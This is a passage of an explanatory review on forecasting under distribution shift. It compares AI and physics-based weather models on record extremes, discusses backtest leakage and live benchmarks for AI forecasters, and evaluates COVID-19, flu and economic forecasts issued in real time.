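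For heat, by contrast, the AI ensembles' advantage over the physics-based ensemble grew with distance beyond the old record. Two days ahead, their threshold-weighted scores were 18–34% better at the old record and 55–62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. Ten days ahead, the advantage rose from 2–10% to 26–46% over the same range. For cold, the AI ensembles were 34–41% better at the old record two days ahead, but most of them lost some of this advantage further out.

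The AI ensembles did less well on wind. Two days ahead, three of them were 16–19% better than the physics-based ensemble at the old record, while GenCast-mini was 29% worse. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were also about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better.

The growing advantage for heat is less impressive than it looks, because only 28 cases in the whole year exceeded the record by at least two standard deviations, and many of them may be neighboring cells in a single heat wave. The physics-based ensemble also forecast such extremes 8.3 times as often as they occurred, so most of the AI ensembles' advantage came from avoiding false alarms. On the 28 cases themselves, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's.

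Avoiding false alarms matters when forecasting rare events, since an emergency service that keeps preparing for heat waves that never come will eventually stop. But a model could also avoid them by rarely forecasting extreme heat, which is what a soft cap would cause. WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen forecast these extremes about two thirds as often as they occurred. The other two AI ensembles forecast them more than twice as often, which does not fit a cap. For cold, the AI ensembles also did better on the extremes that happened.

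### Two versions of what happened

Scoring a forecast requires knowing the outcome, but nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell. Researchers instead use an *analysis* of the weather, such as ERA5 or the European centre's operational analysis. The operational analysis supplies the starting conditions for HRES. It has a finer grid than ERA5 and uses a newer version of the physical model.

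ERA5 and the operational analysis agree well enough on ordinary weather but not on records. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both. Many of the differences are in mountains and along coasts, where ERA5's coarser grid smooths out local contrasts.

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured the AI models' errors against ERA5 and those of HRES against the operational analysis. This is common practice, meant to avoid penalizing a model for differences between the two products. *Beyond the record* shows how much the measured errors depend on this choice. For the 2020 records identified in ERA5, the researchers kept the forecasts fixed and changed only the reference data. The table gives the root mean squared errors of forecasts two days ahead.

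| Records | Data used to measure errors | HRES | The three AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42–1.48 |
| Heat (°C) | Operational analysis | 0.87 | 1.40–1.49 |
| Cold (°C) | ERA5 | 2.51 | 1.91–2.26 |
| Cold (°C) | Operational analysis | 1.25 | 1.69–1.70 |
| Wind (m/s) | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.50–1.60 |
| Wind (m/s) | Operational analysis | 1.16 | 1.43–1.53 |

For heat and cold, each side wins when forecasts are scored against the data it was trained on or started from. When each is scored against its own data, as in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, HRES wins on heat by 0.87 to at least 1.42. The heat ranking also reverses in cases where HRES and an AI model both forecast a record. So for temperature, the choice of reference data can change the winner even without selection by outcome.

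Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, using the operational analysis as the reference for all three, and HRES performed better. The table suggests that this reference favors HRES. But GraphCast performed worse even though its developers had adapted its operational version to that analysis with data from 2016 to 2021, which included the test year.

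For wind, HRES had the smallest errors on observed records against both ERA5 and the operational analysis. This part of the original finding holds up best, though it too depends on which cases are selected. When HRES and an AI model both forecast a wind record, the AI model was more accurate against ERA5, and the results against the operational analysis were mixed.

The results for ensembles depend just as much on the reference dataset. Wessel and colleagues scored forecasts against the operational analysis, to which developers had adapted both of the AI models tested. Against ERA5, most of the AI advantage on heat records disappeared, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score three days ahead. An older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, did well against ERA5 and worst of all against the operational analysis.

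To settle the question, Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with temperatures measured at 5,778 weather stations. For records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 7% better. At three and a half days, the improvements were 19% and 16%. Between 50% and 52% of station records were higher than every member's forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. The AI models still did better, but by much less than in the comparison with the operational analysis. The station measurements are the most independent reference in the dispute, although both analyses also use them.

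### How new is a local record?

The ensemble results show which system gave better probabilities for record heat in 2022. They are weaker evidence on whether AI models can extrapolate, because a global model's training data may include weather similar to a local record, as with GraphCast and the Dubai rain. A weather pattern can also be unlike anything in the training data without breaking a record.

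The models were also trained on different periods, WeatherNext 2 on data up to 2021 and GenCast-mini on data up to 2018. If the 1979–2021 record was set in 2020, a value one degree above it could exceed GenCast-mini's training range by more than one degree. Zhang and colleagues tested 2020 with a version of GraphCast trained on data up to 2019, so some of the "records" since 2017 may have been within its training range.

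*Beyond the record* and the 2020 comparison by Biegert and colleagues both use grid cells 1.5 degrees across, or about 170 km at the equator. Averaging over cells this large flattens the local peaks that do the most damage and may hide weaknesses of models that produce overly smooth forecasts. Wessel and colleagues used a much finer grid, but only for temperature, which varies more smoothly than wind or rain.

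Both ensemble studies also use a single test year. The hundreds of thousands of records come from a limited number of heat waves, so 2023 or 2024 could give a different ranking. The European centre has also increased the resolution of its physics-based ensemble since 2022.

Published reviews do not yet cover the latest studies in this dispute. In November 2026, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* summarized 73 peer-reviewed studies and concluded that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking events better than data-driven models. That conclusion relies heavily on Zhang and colleagues, because few of the other studies examine records, and the review excludes preprints, including the two ensemble studies from October. It notes that almost all tests on records have used deterministic models trained on squared error, for which the forecaster's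 dilemma is a particular problem.

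## Backtests, leaked answers and live tests

The tests on weather records were backtests, which economists, retailers and hospital analysts also use, often to choose between models. A backtest measures skill only at the kinds of change that occurred during the test period, and it overstates that skill if information about the outcomes leaked into the model.

### Building a backtest

Suppose the hospital wants to know how well a model would have forecast its admissions. Fitting the model to eight years of data and testing it on the next two gives a single fit and a single test period. The standard method instead moves the *forecast origin*, the date on which the forecaster is supposed to be standing, through the record:

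1. Pick an origin, such as March 1, 2021.
2. Fit the model to the data that the hospital had on that date.
3. Forecast the next seven days.
4. Move the origin forward by a week and repeat until the record ends.
5. Average the scores of all the forecasts.

To save computing time, the analyst can also fit the model once and move only the forecast window, as Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*. Fitting once shows how the model's accuracy changes as time passes, while refitting at every origin shows how well the whole routine of forecasting and refitting works.

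The hospital's current data for the period up to March 1 differ from the data it had on that day. Laboratories report some flu tests late, so today's records include cases that nobody knew about at the time. Statistical agencies also revise their figures for growth and inflation, so economists keep real-time datasets that store each published version. Analysts can also introduce hindsight, for example by leaving out an input because they know it stopped being useful in 2020.

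### Calm and turbulent months

Suppose model A has an average squared error of 1 in calm months and 10 in turbulent ones, while model B has 1.5 and 4. Over 90 calm months and 10 turbulent ones, A averages 1.9 and B averages 1.75, so B has the lower error in a backtest on the whole record. A has the lower error in a test on the calm months alone, and adding more calm months only makes the analyst more confident in choosing A.

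If a share $q$ of future months is turbulent, the two models do equally well when $0.5(1-q) = 6q$, which gives $q = 7.7\%$, or one month in 13. B is the better choice if turbulence is more common than that. In the record, one month in ten was turbulent, but if all ten turbulent months belong to the same recession, the record is weak evidence of how often recessions happen. In that case, B's error of 4 also comes from a single recession, and B could do worse than A in a pandemic.

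### Testing whether a ranking is stable

In 1995, Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published what became the usual test for comparing two forecasters. It takes the difference in their losses in each period, $d_t = L_{A,t} - L_{B,t}$, and divides the average difference by its standard error:

$$\mathrm{DM} = \frac{\bar{d}}{\mathrm{SE}(\bar{d})}$$

A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In the example, ignoring all other noise, $d_t$ is −0.5 in calm months and 6 in turbulent ones, with an average of 0.15. If the turbulent months are scattered at random, the standard error is about 0.2 and the statistic is 0.8. If they form a single run, the standard error must allow for correlation between neighboring months, which raises it to about 0.5 and lowers the statistic to 0.3. Either way, the difference between the models is not significant, even though B is far better in turbulent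 months.

Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi developed tests for such cases. Their *fluctuation test* of 2010 calculates a similar statistic in a moving window and compares its largest value with a stricter limit, because a large value is more likely to occur by chance when there are many windows. For a window of ten months out of 100, the limit is about 3.4. The window that covers the turbulent months gives 3.9, so the test detects that the ranking changed. With a window of 20 months, the statistic peaks at 2.5, below the limit of 3.2, and the test misses the change. The analyst has to choose the window's length without knowing how long the turbulence will last.

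Their 2009 test for *forecast breakdown* examines one model at a time. It subtracts the model's average loss on its fitting data from each later loss, and checks whether the average difference is too large to be due to chance. If the analyst fitted A to calm months, the difference in turbulent months is $10 - 1 = 9$. A breakdown does not prove that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. If the variance of the noise doubles, squared errors also rise, even though no other point forecast would have done better.

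Rossi's survey *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* recommends testing forecast performance directly, because a break in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for its performance to change. For example, flu data improve the hospital's forecasts only while flu cases vary. The improvement disappears in a year when cases stay flat, even though flu still leads to admissions at the same rate. Conversely, if that rate changes while cases stay near their average, the forecasts may hardly get worse.

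The survey also recommends local measures of performance over averages across the whole record. For instance, the US Federal Reserve and a panel of professional forecasters both predicted too little inflation in the 1970s and too much in the two decades after 1980, so some of these errors cancel in an average over the whole period.

These tests also have limits. Rossi cites Diebold's warning that a forecast test can have less power than a full-sample test for checking one specific feature of a model. Researchers can also mislead readers by trying many models and reporting only the one that did best in the backtest. And a ranking of models may not last long enough to be useful. Most models that had predicted stock returns well in the past, especially during the oil shock of the early 1970s, later forecast them less accurately than the historical average did. Some trading rules stopped working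 soon after researchers published them, possibly because investors had started using them.

### Models trained on the test period

A *time-series foundation model* is a large neural network trained once on many series, such as electricity use, traffic and share prices, then applied to new series without refitting. A rolling origin no longer guarantees a fair test of such a model, because its training data may include the test series or related series from the same dates.

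Meyer and colleagues traced the use of 401 datasets in 22 published models and found that developers had used all but 6% of the datasets to train or tune at least one model. They had trained some models on a dataset of Australian electricity demand and tested others on it. Overlaps are hard to spot because the same data circulate under different names and at different scales.

Leakage can occur even when the model has never seen the test series. In an experiment that Meyer and colleagues describe, other researchers forecast metro ridership in Madrid with a model trained on bus, road and train data. The average error was 439 when the training data ended before the test period, but fell to 248 when the data extended through it.

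Meyer and colleagues then ran a test on the COVID-19 stock market crash. They trained a small neural network on seven stock indices and several hundred unrelated series, and used it to forecast an eighth index, the S&P 500, in 2020. The seven indices made up less than 1% of the training data. One version was trained on the indices only up to December 2019, and the other was trained on them through 2020. Up to May 1, the second version's average error was about 190 points, compared with 217 for the first, and it did better in eight of ten runs. After that date, the two performed almost equally.

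This kind of leakage is a particular problem in studies of distribution shift. When a shock hits many series at once, a model can learn about it from the other series, so a backtest through 2020 can make the model appear to have predicted the crash. The experiment covers only one crash and one small model, so it can't show how much leakage inflates the scores of released models.

One type of leakage seems to have a small effect. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) studied Chronos, a family of foundation models whose training files are public. They compared its forecasts for 299 stretches of daily rainfall from those files with its forecasts for 300 stretches from nearby gauges that were not in the training data. After adjusting for difficulty, they concluded with 97.5% confidence that training on a gauge had lowered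 the model's loss by less than 5–6%.

A likely reason is that Chronos saw each day of these records only about once in training. When the researchers planted copies of series in the training data of several models, most needed between 8 and 80 exposures before they forecast the copies measurably better. The comparison between the two groups of gauges does not measure leakage between related series, because both groups had recorded many of the same storms as gauges in the training data.

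Meyer and colleagues propose letting developers train on any data and testing every model on data from after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. This ranks models fairly, but a model's score on new data can differ from its score on old data for reasons other than leakage. Yang and colleagues found that, at the same set of gauges, rainfall from June 2024 onward was easier to forecast than rainfall from 2010–2014. The gap was about twice the difference between the two groups they wanted to compare.

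### Interventions missing from the history

A model may also fail because the history of a series contains no sign of what is about to change it. Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this to argue against universal time-series models. Suppose the next outcome is

$$Y = f(X) + bU + \epsilon$$

where $X$ is the history and $U$ is an intervention, such as a new policy, that is independent of the history. A forecaster who sees only $X$ has an expected squared error of at least $b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(U)$, plus the variance of the noise. If the closure of a neighboring emergency department would add 30 patients and has a 1% chance of happening on any day, this floor is $30^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99$, or about 9. Everyday noise at the hospital has a variance of 144. A benchmark that averages over ordinary days would hardly register the problem, but on the day of the closure the forecast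 is about 30 patients too low.

The same floor applies to a model fitted to a single series, so it is a reason not to rely on history alone, rather than a specific objection to training on many series. Dai and colleagues do object to training on many series. They argue that similar-looking histories can come from incompatible processes, such as a share price and a machine approaching its set point, and that a universal model has to average over them. They accept training across closely related fields, such as traffic and electricity demand, and agree that a general model is useful for a series with little history.

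Defenders of universal models point to the models' accuracy on benchmarks of unfamiliar series. Dai and colleagues attribute this success partly to leakage and partly to scores that reward smooth forecasts. The rainfall study makes the leakage explanation less convincing for at least one kind of data. Dai and colleagues propose adding a component that reads outside information, such as news, and signals to the forecasting model when conditions have changed, though this would help in the hospital example only if someone had announced the closure.

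They also want benchmarks to report *time to recovery*, the number of periods after a break until the error is back at its earlier average:

$$\mathrm{TTR} = \min\{k \ge 1 : E(t_I + k) \le E_{\text{baseline}}\}$$

Here $t_I$ is the time of the break and $E$ is the error. This measure captures recovery time, which an average error doesn't show, but it counts a single lucky forecast as a recovery. Suppose mean daily admissions rise from 120 to 150 and the hospital keeps forecasting 120. With a standard deviation of 12, the absolute error still falls to its old average of 9.6 or below on about 4% of days. The measure would therefore record a recovery after 23 days on average, even though the forecast had not changed. Averaging the error over a week or two would make such false recoveries much less likely.

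### Language models and known outcomes

Language models can read about interventions in the news, and they can forecast events that have no numerical history, such as whether a parliament will pass a bill. A model that has already read about an event can't forecast it fairly, so researchers test models on events after their training cutoff, the date at which the training data end. But the stated cutoff may be wrong, and later rounds of training can add newer information. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know the outcomes.

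Many systems also search the web before they forecast. In a backtest, the search tool is supposed to return only pages from before the forecast date, but search engines sometimes date pages wrongly, and publishers update old articles.

The choice of questions can also give away answers, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) discusses. Suppose a researcher in 2026 collects questions that already have answers, and one asks whether a hospital will open a new wing before 2030. Nobody could know yet that the answer is no, so it must be yes. Someone who writes questions from old news is also more likely to ask about a closure that happened than about one that nobody ever considered.

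Small leaks can matter because the differences between good forecasters are small. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that its AI system was statistically indistinguishable from *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that this was a backtest, in which the system had a Brier score of 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111. A forecaster with a score of 0.111 who learned the answers to 3% of the questions would also score 0.108. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. If the system read 20 results per question and leaks were independent, more than a quarter of the questions would have at least one leaked result, though not every leak reveals the answer.

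### ForecastBench and FutureEval

A live test avoids these problems by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. The best-known live test for AI is ForecastBench, run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a program generates the rest from data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. For the market questions, forecasters receive the market's probability from ten days before the deadline.

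In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On questions generated from data, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

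The human forecasts date from July 2024, so the two sides answered different questions. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, but says this comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasts, but the institute also saw the need for newer human forecasts and planned to collect them in fall 2026.

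A system can also do well just by copying the market. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a forecaster would score on market questions by submitting the probability it had been shown. The scale runs from 0 to 100, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores about 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the market's probability | 51.5 |
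| The same models, with it | 68.1 |
| Copying the probability shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than copying the market. Cassi AI and the superforecasters did better, but neither lead is significant after a correction for testing 527 entries. Dominus considers it fair to test these two without the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand, and both leads are then significant. Much of an ordinary system's score on these questions therefore comes from the market, while the best systems seem to improve on it.

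Metaculus runs a live test with newer human forecasts. In its FutureEval tournaments, AI systems ("bots") and professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions, and compares them with the combined forecasts of ten professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

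| Tournament | Bot team's score | Significant lead for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer results, reported on December 1 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), are the closest so far. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August in another Metaculus competition, open to both humans and AI. By late 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting about as accurately as top human forecasters on the questions in these tests.

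### Large shifts in live tests

Epidemiologists and central banks published forecasts throughout the COVID-19 pandemic, so some live forecasts have been tested under a large shift. The AI benchmarks cover so many subjects that some of the processes behind their questions have probably changed since 2024. But their main results are averages over all questions or question types, which don't show how accuracy changed when a process changed.

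The choice of questions also limits how much a shift could affect the scores. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions with known outcomes are mostly those with the shortest horizons, which leave little time for conditions to change. Dominus found that half of the market questions had a market probability within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. A surprise on one of these would badly hurt a forecaster's score, but on most of them forecasters score well by agreeing with the consensus.

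Running a test for longer would help more than adding questions. If a large shift occurs in a particular field once a decade on average, a two-year test has about an 18% chance of including one, whether it has 100 questions or 10,000.

A forecaster can also fail by seeing a shift where there is none. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices moved sharply toward an end to the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases. Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. A system that closely followed market prices would have been wrong. This is one case, chosen by a company with an interest in the result, but it shows why a live test should score forecasts after apparent shifts as well as real ones.

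Forecasters can prepare for a shift by answering conditional questions, such as how a given election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) lists such questions among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters and says researchers still need to learn how accuracy declines on less traditional questions. Live tests of conditional forecasts are slow because a forecast can be scored only if its condition occurs, and the conditions that matter most for large shifts are rare.

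## Forecasts issued in real time: epidemics and economies

During the COVID-19 pandemic, live forecasts faced several large shifts in three years, including new variants, lockdowns and mass vaccination. Researchers and public health agencies set up *forecast hubs*, where independent teams submit forecasts every week in a common format. The organizers store the forecasts, combine them into an ensemble and score them once the outcomes are known. Central banks also publish economic forecasts on fixed dates, so anyone can compare them with what happened.

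### What a recorded forecast can show

Live forecasts largely avoid the leakage that can distort a backtest. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, point out that even a backtest that imitates late and noisy data retains some benefit of hindsight. They also registered their evaluation rules on October 8, 2020, four days before the first forecasts came in, so they couldn't later choose whichever score or period made the models look best.

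However, the record of a failed forecast doesn't show why it failed. Suppose a model forecasts 1,000 cases and the authorities report 600. People may have started avoiding each other, laboratories may have run out of tests, or the model may have been poor all along. All three produce the same error, but only the first is a change in the epidemic itself.

### Intervals that failed when cases rose

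*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases one to four weeks ahead, which 24 teams issued between August 2020 and December 2021. About 9.4 million of the forecasts were for single counties. These were far from independent tests, because neighboring counties go through the same waves.

During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes. In November 2020, this was true even of the hub ensemble's one-week-ahead intervals. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had been publishing the ensemble's forecasts. In the last set, from December 2021, the intervals missed the reported cases in most places at every horizon, and the CDC stopped posting the forecasts.

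The hub also ran a baseline that repeats last week's count and bases the width of its intervals on past changes. Lopez and colleagues compared the models with this baseline using the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS from a forecast's stated intervals. Of the 22 teams' models, only 7 beat the baseline for states, and 11 beat it for the whole country. Although the baseline always predicts no change, its wider intervals alone let it beat most models even when cases were rising or falling.

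One model, LNQ-ens1, had coverage of at least 90% for counties, states and the country, and outscored the ensemble. But its team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so its record leaves out two of the three waves in which the other models did worst.

Flu forecasts had a similar problem after the pandemic. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) studies a CDC project in which teams forecast weekly hospital admissions in each state. The table gives the coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals.

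| Season | Average, 1 week ahead | Average, 4 weeks ahead | Worst week, 1 week ahead | Worst week, 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 89.6% | 83.7% | 75% | 62% |
| 2022–23 | 85.7% | 77.9% | 29% | 15% |

The misses clustered in periods of rapid change, although the averages look tolerable. In fall 2022, flu arrived unusually early, and admissions climbed to 26,600 a week by the start of December. Most hospitals had been required to report flu admissions only since February 2022, so the teams also had little data on how fast admissions can rise. Twelve of 18 models beat the baseline that season, up from 6 of 23 the season before, so beating this simple rule did not show that a model's intervals were reliable.

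### Turning points

In these studies, forecasts tend to be too low while a wave is growing and too high once it has peaked. US teams predicted an increase more often for weeks at the peak of a wave than for weeks when cases were growing. In Germany, cases leveled off in early November 2020 after a partial lockdown and a change in testing, and many models, including the ensemble, predicted too many cases. The same happened in Poland just after the peak in mid-November.

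Missing a change in growth leads to large forecast errors in epidemics because cases grow exponentially. Cases that rise by 40% a week multiply by 3.8 in four weeks. If that growth stops today, a forecast that extrapolates it will be 40% too high next week and 284% too high in four weeks. If flat cases instead start growing by 40% a week, a forecast of no change will be about 74% too low after four weeks.

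This is partly why simple rules are hard to beat. For German cases two weeks ahead, repeating last week's count scored almost as well as the ensemble of all the models. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained seven of nine outcomes in Germany and six of nine in Poland.

An epidemic can reach a turning point without a distribution shift. Even if the virus and people's behavior stay the same, a wave slows once enough people are immune. Some of these failures therefore show how hard it is to forecast an epidemic under fixed conditions.

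Australia's Omicron wave, by contrast, combined several shifts. Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, evaluated about 100,000 forecasts that their group made for the government from 2020 to 2022. While Australia was suppressing the virus, about half of outcomes fell inside the 50% intervals, as they should. Around the start of 2022, the country reopened, the Omicron BA.1 variant reduced the protection from vaccines, testing habits changed and schools closed for the summer. The forecasts missed the surge in cases and then put the peak about two weeks too late.

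### Bad data or a changed epidemic?

To test whether poor data caused the failures in the US, Lopez and colleagues repeated their analysis without the weeks whose counts the authorities later revised, and again without the weeks that contained outliers. The results hardly changed. This makes reporting errors an unlikely main cause, but it doesn't rule out gradual changes in who got tested. The researchers also couldn't work out why some models did better than others, because teams described their methods only briefly and often changed them.

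In Germany and Poland, some causes of forecast errors were easier to identify. On November 24, 2020, Poland added 22,000 cases from previous weeks to its records. Two Polish teams allowed for this in their forecasts and the others did not. In Germany, most models forecast too few deaths in December. Total cases had been level, but cases were still rising among the oldest people, who were most likely to die. A model that used only total cases therefore faced a conditional shift, even if the risk of death at each age had stayed the same. Bracher and colleagues suggest that this likely explains the low forecasts, since few of the models included age.

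The Australian teams tried to correct forecasts that peaked too late by changing their models' assumptions about immunity and the share of infections that tests detect. When they refitted the models to the cases so far, other parameters changed to compensate, and the forecasts stayed much the same. Several explanations fitted the rising part of the wave, and the teams couldn't distinguish between them using case counts alone.

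Forecasts also influenced Australian policy, which affected the number of cases. If a new policy would explain how a forecast was wrong, Moss and colleagues counted the forecast as a success. This is reasonable when people acted on a warning, but it requires judging which errors to excuse.

### Variants hidden in the totals

Some shifts that looked sudden in the case counts were visible earlier in other data. Suppose a country has 1,000 cases a week. An old variant causes 950 of them, and its cases are falling by 20% a week, while a new variant causes the other 50, and its cases are growing by 40% a week.

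| Week | Old variant | New variant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 608 | 98 | 706 |
| 4 | 389 | 192 | 581 |
| 6 | 249 | 376 | 625 |
| 8 | 159 | 738 | 897 |

Neither variant's behavior changes, yet the total falls for five weeks and then climbs. A forecaster in week 4 who extrapolates the latest weekly decline of 7% would predict about 440 cases for week 8, less than half the actual number. Someone who knew each variant's share could forecast the rebound several weeks ahead.

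In March 2021, the Alpha variant drove COVID-19 cases back up in Germany and Poland. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2022), in *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, found that most models did not predict the rise. Only 4 of the 15 models represented more than one variant, and only in some weeks.

In early June 2022, cases in Australia were falling, and the Australian group's June 11 forecasts predicted further declines in every state and territory. On June 16, the group received the genetic data it needed from New South Wales and used it to estimate how much faster the BA.5 variant was spreading than its predecessors. The next forecasts predicted increases everywhere, although case counts were not yet rising. Cases began to rise later that month and peaked in July.

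This is a single success, and it came after BA.5 had arrived. Nobody in the group had predicted that the variant would evolve. But it shows that one data series can reveal a coming shift that another does not. Deaths are easier to forecast than cases for a similar reason, since reported cases rise several weeks before deaths do. Over both periods of the German and Polish study, the ensemble's death forecasts were well calibrated even at longer horizons, while its case forecasts were well calibrated only one week ahead and, to a lesser degree, two.

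People can also use information that a model lacks. In fall 2020, a forecast that averaged individual human judgments did well in Germany and Poland just after trends changed, perhaps because the participants knew about new restrictions before the effects appeared in the data. But two models that ignored the restrictions also adapted quickly.

### What an ensemble can average away

Ensembles did well in all of these projects but were not always the best. In the US, the hub's ensemble was one of only two forecasts that did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory. The flu ensemble ranked second in accuracy in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23. In Australia, the ensemble rarely came first, but it was first or second about two thirds of the time.

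Part of this advantage is mathematical. If an ensemble mixes $n$ forecast distributions in equal parts, its CRPS can't be worse than the average of its members' scores:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i F_i,\; y\Big) \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{CRPS}(F_i, y)$$

The Australian ensemble was such a mixture, usually of three models, so it could never rank last. Its top-three ranking 98.7% of the time is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

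The formula also shows why ensembles fail at turning points. Suppose three models forecast 130, 150 and 170 hospital admissions. If 150 patients are admitted, the models' average score is 13.3 and the mixture scores 4.4. If 100 are admitted, the average is 50 and the mixture scores 41.1. The mixture lowers the score by 8.9 in both cases because the gain depends only on how much the models disagree. That gain is two thirds of the average score in the first case, where the outcome lies among the forecasts, but less than a fifth in the second, where every forecast is too high.

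Giving more weight to models with a good recent record brought no clear benefit in the US or in Germany and Poland. The best model changed from one phase of the epidemic to the next, so a model's rank in one month was a poor predictor of its rank in the next.

### Scenario projections

A forecast estimates what will happen, so it has to allow for new variants and policies. A *scenario projection* estimates what would happen under stated conditions, such as a certain level of vaccination and no new variant. If $s$ stands for a scenario, the two are related by

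$$P(Y) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(Y \mid s)$$

A scenario projection gives the distribution of outcomes under each scenario, $P(Y \mid s)$, but not the probability of the scenario, $P(s)$. Suppose a hospital can expect 150 admissions a day if a new variant arrives and 110 if it doesn't. If the variant has a 20% chance of arriving, the expected number is 118. Without that probability, the hospital knows what to prepare for in each case but can't calculate an overall expected number.

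Scenarios have purposes besides forecasting. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (2024) lists five, including choosing between policies and watching for possible threats. A scenario that persuades a government to avoid a bad outcome may be useful even though the conditions it assumes never occur.

To evaluate a projection, researchers have to ask whether its conditions came true and whether the model was right given those conditions. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues did this in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023) for 14 rounds of projections published between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round had four scenarios, usually made by combining two assumed levels of each of two uncertain factors, such as vaccination and the transmissibility of a variant. Of the 19 factors the researchers could check, 14 fell between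 the two assumed levels.

Variants that the scenarios had not included were a bigger problem, invalidating 7 of the 14 rounds an average of 22 weeks after the projections began. Later rounds included the possible arrival of a variant that escapes immunity. The researchers judged these scenarios consistent with events, but could not check the scenarios' assumptions about variants against data, although they had done so for other factors.

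For the second question, Howerton and colleagues used only the scenarios closest to reality and dropped all weeks after an unexpected variant had become dominant. The ensemble's 95% intervals for cases then covered 79% of observations, compared with 40% for a typical single model. The researchers describe the ensemble's coverage as near its target, but 21% of observations fell outside the intervals, about four times the intended 5%. Real users of the projections would probably have seen more misses, because they also faced the weeks that the test dropped.

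Other evaluations found large errors. In Norway, a scenario based on a return to normal patterns put the winter peak of young children's hospital admissions for respiratory infections at 915 a month. According to *The accuracy of forecasted hospital admission for respiratory tract infections in children* (2025), the actual peak in 2021 was 1,810. Another scenario put the peak at 1,763, but in January instead of November. In the UK, *A follow up report validating long term predictions of the COVID-19 epidemic* (2024) found that one model's projections for the following year had overestimated infections by a factor of 3 and hospital admissions by a factor of 2.2.

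### British output in 2008

In February 2007, the Bank of England forecast steady growth in the British economy through 2009. A year later, it forecast a distinct slowdown but still greatly underestimated the severe recession that followed. Output at one point fell at an annual rate of 9%, according to Hendry and Mizon (2012) in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*. They doubt that anyone in early 2007 foresaw that bad mortgages in the US would nearly bring down the world economy.

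Hendry and Mizon then tested whether a robust rule would have helped. They fitted an autoregression to British growth from 1989 to 2007 and used it to forecast each quarter from the start of 2008 to mid-2011. The model kept predicting a recovery toward the old average. A differenced version, which added half of the latest change in growth to the latest growth rate, roughly halved the root mean squared error over the first five quarters. In the calmer years before 2008, however, its typical error was 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for the autoregression.

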